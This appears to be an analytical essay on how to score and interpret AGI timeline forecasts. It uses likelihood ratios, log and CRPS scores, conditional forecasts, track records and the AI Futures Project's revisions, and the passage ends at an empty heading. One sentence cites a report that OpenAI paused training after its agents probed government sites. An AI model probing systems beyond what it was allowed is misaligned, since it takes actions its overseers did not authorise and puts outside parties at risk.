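Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI. Forecaster A had given the year a 20% chance, more than any other year, and Forecaster B had given it 5%. The result doesn't refute A, who thought that 2027 would probably pass without AGI, but it counts slightly in B's favour. The likelihood ratio measures how much by dividing the probability that one forecaster gave to the outcome by the probability that the other gave to it.

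| What happens in 2027 | A's probability | B's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 20% | 5% | 4 to 1 for A |
| AGI does not arrive | 80% | 95% | 1.19 to 1 for B |

The ratios are so unequal because A gave arrival four times the probability that B did, while the two nearly agreed on the chance of a year without AGI. A reader who began with no preference between them should be 80% confident in A's forecast after an arrival, and still 46% confident after a year without one. If A gives 20% and B gives 5% to every new year that begins without AGI, about eight years without an arrival would favour B as strongly as one arrival favours A, since (0.95/0.80)⁸ is about 4.

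An arrival in 2027 would be good evidence for A, but it would not prove A right. Someone who had put the odds at 20 to 1 against A would still put them at 5 to 1 against, and the same arrival would favour a third forecaster who had given the year 60% over A by 3 to 1. The ratio also doesn't depend on how the forecasters reached their numbers. Lifland's time-horizon model originally gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and about 30% after the team corrected its mistakes. If a superhuman coder arrives by then, the result will favour the uncorrected version by about 1.8 to 1.

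A missed date becomes stronger evidence against a forecast as more of the forecast's probability falls in the past. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their forecasts for the automated coder (AC). Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's median was January 2030. If there is no AC by that April, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome a 10% chance and Lifland a little under 50%, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1 in Lifland's favour.

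### Two ways to keep score

Likelihood ratios compare forecasters two at a time. Ranking many forecasters over many questions is easier if each one gets a score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores zero, the best possible score, and any lower probability gives a negative score.

If AGI arrives in 2027, A scores ln(0.20) = −1.61 and B scores ln(0.05) = −3.00. If it doesn't, A scores −0.22 and B scores −0.05. The scores differ by 1.39 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, which are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, 4 and 1.19. Adding logarithmic scores therefore ranks forecasters the same way as multiplying likelihood ratios.

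Forecasters do best under this score, on average, by stating what they believe. If A believes 20%, A expects to score 0.2 × (−1.61) + 0.8 × (−0.22), or about −0.50. A would expect −0.64 after copying B's 5%. Someone who gave AGI no chance of arriving in 2027 would score minus infinity if it arrived that year, and no number of later successes could offset that score.

With one probability per calendar year, the logarithmic score treats a near miss like any other miss. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the distance into account. At each moment it takes the forecaster's cumulative probability of arrival, subtracts 0 if AGI has not arrived or 1 if it has, and squares the difference. The score is the total over time, and lower is better:

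CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the cumulative probability at time *t*, and H(t) is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards. If we compare F and H once a year, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028. Forecaster C gave 80% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, while Forecaster D gave 20% to 2028 and 80% to 2031.

| By the end of | C's cumulative probability | D's cumulative probability | Has AGI arrived? | C's squared error | D's squared error |
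|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80% | 0% | No | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2028 | 100% | 20% | Yes | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2029 | 100% | 20% | Yes | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2030 | 100% | 20% | Yes | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2031 | 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.64 | 1.92 |

Both forecasters gave 2028 a 20% chance, so both have a logarithmic score of −1.61. D's CRPS is three times as bad because most of D's probability was three years away from 2028, compared with one year for C.

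A single date counts as a forecast with 100% on that date, and its CRPS is the size of the miss in years. A headline date can therefore be compared with the distribution behind it. The lognormal forecaster from the earlier example had cumulative probabilities of 3%, 22% and 42% for the ends of 2025, 2026 and 2027. If there is no AGI by the end of 2027, that forecaster's sum so far is 0.23, while the sum for someone who announced only "2027" is already 1.

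The CRPS needs a closing date, such as 2050, because otherwise the score could grow forever if AGI never came. It is probably the better score for planning, since a government that prepared for AGI in 2027 would be well prepared if it came in 2028. The logarithmic score is better for deciding whose account of AI progress to believe.

### When the condition fails

The comparison between Kokotajlo and Lifland assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project decided only in August 2026 to make all its forecasts conditional on development going "as fast as is technically feasible". Before then, its supplementary materials implied that the authors had allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but in practice they had hardly considered them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. If one of the team's older dates turns out too early partly because of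 a slowdown, it is therefore hard to score.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that if a bet on a prediction market depends on a condition and the condition fails, the market must refund the money. Similarly, a published forecast whose condition fails would get no score. That is fair to the forecaster, but it also offers an excuse, because someone whose date has passed can usually find a slowdown and say the condition failed.

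Events in 2026 show how easily this could happen. Two days after the August forecast came out, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

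The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" is better judged by how far a pause could have moved the date than by its literal meaning. Taken literally, it was false within days, and the August forecast could never be scored. That can't be the intended meaning, since no company ever works at the greatest speed physically possible. Kokotajlo's forecast put the AC's 10th percentile in January 2027 and its median in November 2027, so he gave each month between them a probability of about 4%. If a two-week pause delayed the AC by two weeks, his chance of an AC by that November would fall from 50% to about 48%. A three-month delay would lower it to about 38%, which is enough to matter.

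A pause of a couple of years would leave almost nothing to score. The AI Futures Project recommends a pause of about that length in its plan for US-China cooperation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

A scorer could extend the forecast's deadline by the length of the delay instead of voiding the forecast. A forecast that misses by two years would then still count as a miss if pauses had delayed the milestone by only three months. The delay is hard to estimate, though. A pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors, and the company's own researchers can do other work in the meantime. Shelving a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, may not delay the AC at all, because the definition concerns what a company can use internally. But a pause at the leading company just before it reaches the milestone could delay the date by the full length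 of the pause.

The team's August model simulates the leading company's training run, so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. Someone could rerun the model with the pauses that actually happened and score the result. Every other input would have to stay as it was in August, because changing those too would produce a new forecast.

In their November forecast, published after these pauses, Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Short pauses like the ones in August presumably don't count as substantial, but people could disagree about a pause of several months. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happens, their assumption will not hold, and the outcome will not show whether their date was right.

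Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions held can also penalize an accurate forecaster. Suppose that in half of all possible futures, AI progress is fast enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, but in 80% of those futures the companies become frightened and pause first. In the other half, progress is slow and nobody pauses. Of every 100 futures, 60 have no pause, and SAR arrives in only 10 of those, or 17%. Yet the right answer to "would SAR arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed down?" is 50%. A forecaster who said 50% would look overconfident because the scorer would have excluded most of the futures with fast progress.

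Astral Codex Ten describes a general flaw in which people ask what is likely *if* something happens, when they want to know what it would *cause*. The AI Futures Project's forecasts seem to be causal, since they concern what is technically feasible. If dangerous abilities make companies pause, a long wait without either a pause or an SAR is fairly good evidence against the forecast, but a pause shouldn't count for or against it unless we know something about how close the paused systems were to an SAR.

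### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Even without a slowdown, people may not agree on whether the milestone has arrived. A company might have reasons to exaggerate its own SAR or to keep quiet about it. Suppose an outside judge always recognises a real SAR, but in a year without one has a 10% chance of announcing one by mistake. If A and B gave SAR 20% and 5%, the chance of an announcement is 28% under A's forecast and 14.5% under B's. An announcement would then favour A by only 1.9 to 1, instead of the 4 to 1 it would with a judge who made no mistakes. A year without an announcement would favour B by 1.19 to 1 with either judge.

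One solution is to name the judge in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about dangers to humanity. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a question on whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. This makes it much clearer how to resolve the question, but participants have to forecast Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

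It matters which of a forecaster's answers the judge scores, because people often give inconsistent ones. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference.

Another solution is to let a panel vote. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. The institute reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, objected that the question asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so "rapid" could win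 even if events didn't fit its description. The critic also objected that an expected share of votes may not be a probability.

The expected vote can be far from a panel member's own probability. For example, a hypothetical member gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because experts disagree even about the present. The expected vote is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice the member's probability. The two would be equal only if the mistakes in both directions balanced, for instance if the whole panel always recognised what had happened.

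The institute said it would correct the first error, the missing words about the best match, in a future version of its report. The critic was less certain about the second objection and called it a "possible error", but the objection looks arithmetically correct. One member of the panel admitted misreading the question. Still, the vote will produce a definite number in 2030, which a question about "rapid progress" alone would not. A score based on the vote would show how well people had predicted the panel's opinion, which is useful as long as nobody reads it as measuring anything else.

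For its most distant questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This let the organisers pay participants without waiting until 2100. The method encourages careful thought, but a group that shares a mistake can still score very well.

### Building a record on nearer questions

Since AGI can arrive only once, nobody can check directly whether a forecaster's 20% chances of AGI come true a fifth of the time. However, people can look at the same forecaster's answers to questions with earlier deadlines. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI at all, but wished the company had also predicted the developments leading up to it.

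In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, nearly five years ahead of the forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

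The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a new set, though the institute says the final result for its question will be at least 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some AI had solved. Luck matters with so few problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each one would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the record is the best result from many models. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but comparing 33% with 14% makes the size of the error seem more certain than it is.

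The XPT offers a larger record, with 38 of its 172 questions answered by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the results with the forecasts. The first three rows of the table cover benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

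| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, but this overstates the evidence because the results weren't independent. Large language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four results together. If the four results count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

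The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups did about equally well. The record therefore supports moving these forecasters' AI predictions earlier, but it doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general.

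Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This makes such a record hard to use for judging AGI forecasts. Someone who had predicted every year since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that year would have been right every time, but the same prediction will be wrong in the year AGI does arrive, which is the year that matters most.

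The AI Futures Project also missed early, but in the opposite direction from Forecaster A. In August 2026, its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's estimate. If the estimate is right, a rival model that had given this outcome a 20% chance would now be favored over the project's model by more than 5 to 1.

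### How far a record carries over

A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Most AGI forecasts, however, reach years or decades ahead. Hadshar finds only limited evidence that the superforecasters' advantage extends to distant dates, to technical subjects such as AI or to events unlike any in the past.

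*Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on public forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. AGI would surely count as consequential, and good average accuracy across a million questions is weak evidence that a forecast on a single unusual one is accurate.

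AI systems may be able to build a forecasting record faster than people can. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Developers can give such a system only the information available before some past event, have it forecast, and repeat this thousands of times. But Astral Codex Ten says researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the AI Futures Project's dates are conditional.

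An expert's record of forecasting benchmark scores can also mislead, because high scores are only part of the way to AGI. An expert might underestimate both how fast scores will rise and how much work will remain once they are high. These mistakes would partly cancel in the expert's AGI date, so correcting only the first would make the date less accurate. This is a reason to prefer questions about real work that are closer to AGI, such as how much AI speeds up research at a leading company, even though they are harder to resolve than questions about test scores.

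In the XPT data, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the record so far is limited evidence about whose long-term views to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A positive outcome would favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a negative one would favor the superforecasters' by 1.09 to 1.

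## What changes in a forecaster's date show

Forecasters usually revise an AGI date several times before it comes due, so we can judge their revisions long before we can score their forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually full records. In January 2026, Lifland and colleagues collected both men's median dates for AGI, defined as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), along with any reasons each had written down or could remember. Kokotajlo's dates go back to 2018.

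| When | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | He raised his chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | | None |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | None for Kokotajlo. Lifland was allowing for a bias toward early dates among people in AI |
| July 2022 | | 2050 | AI did much better than he had forecast on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
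| December 2022 | 2027 | | None, though he had recently joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| February 2025 | 2028 | | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
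| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the two finished models |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
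| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding agents |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed | New estimates from coding uplift and revenue |

The AI Futures Project said only that both men's medians for TED-AI had moved about a year and a half earlier, so the April 2026 dates were calculated by subtracting that amount from their previous medians.

The oldest entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040, and the team later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. Assuming a constant yearly chance would put the median nearer 2061, and his 40% in 2020 would give about 2047 instead of 2050. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. That might not coincide with AGI, so part of the twenty-year drop may have come from answering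 a different question.

The dates for the automated coder (AC) belong in a separate table, since coding automation is the earlier milestone.

| When | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the team had new data from METR, including results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both men shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo cut his from 5.5 months to 4, and his AC median moved about a year and a half earlier. Comparing his January date for AGI (December 2030) with his April date for AC (mid-2028) would give a change of two and a half years, but those dates are for different milestones.

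### Changes that a forecaster should expect

A forecaster with coherent probabilities can expect to change them, but not to raise or lower them on average. If they think a probability will probably be higher next year, and a smaller chance of a much lower one doesn't offset this, they should raise it now.

The invented lognormal forecaster from the earlier example gave a 42% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. By the end of 2026 there is a 22% chance that the milestone has arrived, which would raise that number to 100%. There is a 78% chance that it hasn't, which would lower it to 25%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the original 42%:

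0.22 × 100% + 0.78 × 25% ≈ 42%

This rule doesn't apply to the median. If dates holding *p*% of the probability have passed without an arrival, the new median is the date that used to be at the 50 + *p*/2 percentile. With 22% gone, it is the old 61st percentile, which for this forecaster is in late April 2029. The next table continues the example, assuming the forecaster learns only that the milestone hasn't arrived.

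| Date of the forecast | Median | Modal year | Probability of the modal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | July 2028 | 2027 | 20% |
| End of 2026 | April 2029 | 2027 | 25% |
| End of 2027 | April 2030 | 2028 | 26% |
| End of 2028 | May 2031 | 2029 | 26% |

From the end of 2026 onward, this forecaster's median is always about 2.3 years away, so the date keeps moving later even though the opinions behind it have not changed since April 2025. During 2025 and 2026, the median moves nine months later, while the modal year stays the same and becomes more probable.

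The drift looks stronger than it should because the public sees updated medians only in futures where AGI hasn't arrived. The mean date stays the same on average when futures where AGI has arrived are included. It starts in September 2029. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the mean moves to August 2030. If it has, the average arrival date is June 2026. Weighting these dates by their probabilities, 78% and 22%, gives September 2029 again.

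Drift can also disappear if the forecaster can watch AI approaching the milestone. Suppose AGI requires ten doublings of some measure and a forecaster expects each to take four months, which gives a median of 40 months. If the first five take exactly 20 months, the median should still be month 40, but with a narrower range around it. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Progress may have been about what he expected, or good news and drift may have cancelled out. A median given only as a year could also have moved by several months without the year changing.

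### Telling drift from a change of mind

The test for drift is to remove the dates that have passed from the old distribution, scale up the remaining probabilities to total 1, and check whether the result matches the new forecast.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. The lognormal forecaster also had a median in mid-2028 in April 2025, so the example shows roughly how much of that move was drift. By the end of 2025, only 3% of the lognormal forecaster's probability was on dates that had passed, enough to move the median by about six weeks. More than half the probability would have had to pass to move it to the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's real distribution had a different shape, but no plausible shape would turn nine months of waiting into a move of two and a half years, so he had changed his mind. The same goes for Lifland, whose median moved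 by about three and a half years over the same period.

Moves to an earlier date are easier to judge, since drift never makes a median earlier. The April 2026 revisions must therefore have come from new evidence, new reasoning or a change in the question.

A forecaster can change their mind and still give the same median that drift alone would have produced. Comparing the probabilities of the remaining years with one another will reveal the change. Drift multiplies the probability of every remaining year by the same factor, which is 1.28 for the lognormal forecaster at the end of 2026, so their ratios stay the same. For that forecaster, 2027 was 1.3 times as likely as 2028 before the update and still is afterwards. If the new forecast made 2028 the likelier of the two, something other than the passage of time would have changed it.

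A change in a forecaster's date is not reliable evidence of a change in their views if the question has also changed. In August 2026, the team began assuming that nobody slows AI down. An author who had previously allowed for government intervention would then have given an earlier date without changing their opinion about AI. The effect was probably small, because the authors had given slowdowns little thought before.

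### The press errors of January 2026

After the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had postponed their prediction. That was correct, but Lifland and colleagues listed three kinds of error in the coverage.

The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had once been confident a milestone would arrive in 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the team's old most likely year with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. The Post also compared that year with a new median from Kokotajlo. All four newspapers attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's inputs.

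Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (2026) repeated the Guardian's story for Romanian readers, reporting that autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and that superintelligence was now expected in 2034. It noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team had later dates, but still presented the old date alongside the new ones. In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave May 2031 as the new date for automated coding and put the delay at about four years.

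The size of the delay depends on which numbers one compares.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| The scenario's year against the model's date for automated coding | 2027 | May 2031 | About 4 years |

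The 2028 in the first row is the peak of the distribution Ord described. The last row happens to be close to Lifland's change in forecast, but the headlines were about Kokotajlo, whose most likely date had moved by only about a year.

一色 also attributed the new dates to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. Kokotajlo and colleagues said the main reason was that, in the new model, AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The dates moved earlier again in April because of how well AI could code, whereas a reader who believed the first explanation would have expected that to happen if data centres went up quickly.

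The authors accepted part of the blame. They called comparing old modes with new medians wrong but "tricky", since "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. Accepting part of the blame seems fair, because a journalist in January 2026 had a famous year in a title and a new date on a website, and would have needed to look quite hard to find two modes or two medians to compare.

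### Responsiveness or instability

Kokotajlo moved his dates later through 2025 and earlier through 2026, and in November the team concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all. These changes could mean that he was following the evidence or that the dates were never worth much.

Most of the stated reasons support the first reading. In 2022 Lifland moved his date earlier after AI did better on benchmarks than he had forecast, and in 2025 he moved it later after critics found errors in his model. FutureSearch charted several forecasters and found that the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said at the time that many people had done so as they realized how uneven AI's abilities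 were. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* argues that such individual changes are more informative than a change in a crowd's forecast, which may come entirely from different people answering. That is right, though changes by individuals who read one another's posts are not independent evidence.

Kokotajlo also predicted nearer events in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI that he published in 2021. When *AI 2027* launched, one of his co-authors on it wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had been right about almost all of the events up to then. The post also lists some errors. US restrictions on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he had predicted, and the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

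But some of the changes have little to do with evidence about AI. Lifland can't remember exactly why he moved his date to 2038, and thinks he moved it to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. The opinions of a forecaster's social circle are some evidence, but they shouldn't count for much if the circle formed because its members shared the belief. The December 2025 redesign of the model also moved the dates more than new evidence did, so another redesign could move them again.

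Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he reacted too little to the news each time. A forecaster who reacts fully to each piece of news shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go, and drift would have pushed the date later. The run doesn't prove that he underreacted, since all five moves may have happened because language models improved faster than people expected.

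Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), says the November revisions look like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so a METR report that broadly confirmed it should not have been such a shock. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

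The 2025 revisions look worse in hindsight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Many forecasters were moving their dates later while AI was progressing faster than most groups had expected. Todd was the only forecaster in FutureSearch's chart whose date moved earlier across 2025, and he now thinks he too underestimated progress. These findings count against Lifland's move to 2035 more than against Kokotajlo's to 2030, because Kokotajlo had started from a scenario in which AI advanced faster than it actually did.

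There is a way to check whether someone's probabilities move too much. Take an event with a fixed deadline, square each change in the forecaster's probability and add the squares up until the outcome is known. For a coherent forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the total should on average be

p × (1 − p)

The squared changes in a forecast that starts at 50% should therefore add up to 0.25 on average. If a forecaster goes from 50% to 20%, returns to 50% and then learns the answer, the total is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.43. Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 has followed roughly this path. He gave 50% in January 2024, and the chance was less than 27% in the distribution Ord described in March 2026. In November the team's members gave between 35% and 65%. His total will probably be above average, but a single forecaster's total can be far from the average by luck. If a hundred forecasters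 averaged 0.43, they would clearly be overreacting.

Disagreement between the authors may be a better guide to how far a date can be trusted. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update found it interesting that three forecasters with similar information expected such different speeds. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians were 26 months apart, about as much as either man had changed his own median since the winter. They use the same model and see the same data, so most of that gap must come from judgement, and new evidence won't necessarily remove it.

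How much the instability matters depends on the decision. From December 2022 to August 2026, every AGI median that Kokotajlo gave was between 2027 and the end of 2030. Someone who trusted him would have had the same answer throughout about whether to prepare for AGI this decade, but would have had to change plans more than once if they needed to choose between 2028 and 2030. Lifland's medians ranged from 2050 to 2031 in less than three years, so a person who had planned a career around the first of them would have had good reason to make a new plan.

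## Measuring reality against the scenario's pace

A scenario with dated numbers lets its authors check their forecast before its main event comes due. If AI reaches a certain score in October, but the scenario had it doing so in August, progress has been slower than they expected, and later events may well be late too. Kokotajlo and Lifland made this comparison for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the events they had described only in words were on schedule.

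### Grading the first nine months

The team compared reality with its numerical predictions about benchmarks, time horizons, company finances, computing power and the use of AI in research. For each measure it estimated a pace ratio. A ratio of 1 means progress matched the scenario, 2 means it was twice as fast, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The simplest way to calculate the ratio is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.

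SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which AI systems fix real faults in open-source software, makes a good example. The authors started from a score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1:

pace ratio = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

So AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on this benchmark. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents predicted a best score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual best was 81%.

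If reality reaches the same value as the scenario but later, one can instead divide the time it took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. It reaches $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, but reached it in October in reality. Two or three months of the scenario therefore took about six real months, a ratio of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The team's figure was 0.44, according to a comment by Lifland on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

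The table gives the main measures. The SWE-bench ratio comes from the calculation above. The revenue ratio follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%. The other ratios are the team's.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead of that course | 1.04 |
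| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) | 0.44 |
| Computing power | A model trained with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025, and rapid growth in data centres | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 | No single figure |
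| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about what the authors had assumed for April 2025 | 0.17 |

The last ratio is easy to misread because the scenario was written before METR published its experiment in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project says that, without this study, it overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

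An invented example shows how such a mistake affects the ratio. Suppose a scenario's starting estimate was that AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025, and its prediction for early 2026 was 1.5 times, but the true values were 1.05 and 1.25. Measured from the mistaken starting value, the gain is 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, a ratio of 0.17. Measured from the true starting value, the gain is 0.2 of the predicted 0.3, a ratio of 0.67.

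Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17% of what was predicted, and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that uplift was growing about as fast as expected but from a lower level. (Lifland wrote in the same discussion that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, presumably meaning 17% as fast.) The lower level still means a delay, because AI has further to go before it can automate research. But a delay of a few months from a late start need not grow, whereas a slower pace would add to it every year.

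The team calculated an overall figure by averaging the predictions in each category and then averaging the results. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower range because seven of its 15 predictions were about the amount of computing power. Most of its uncertainty about AGI concerns what AI can do with a given amount, so it did not want the computing power category to count for almost half.

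### Judging the events without numbers

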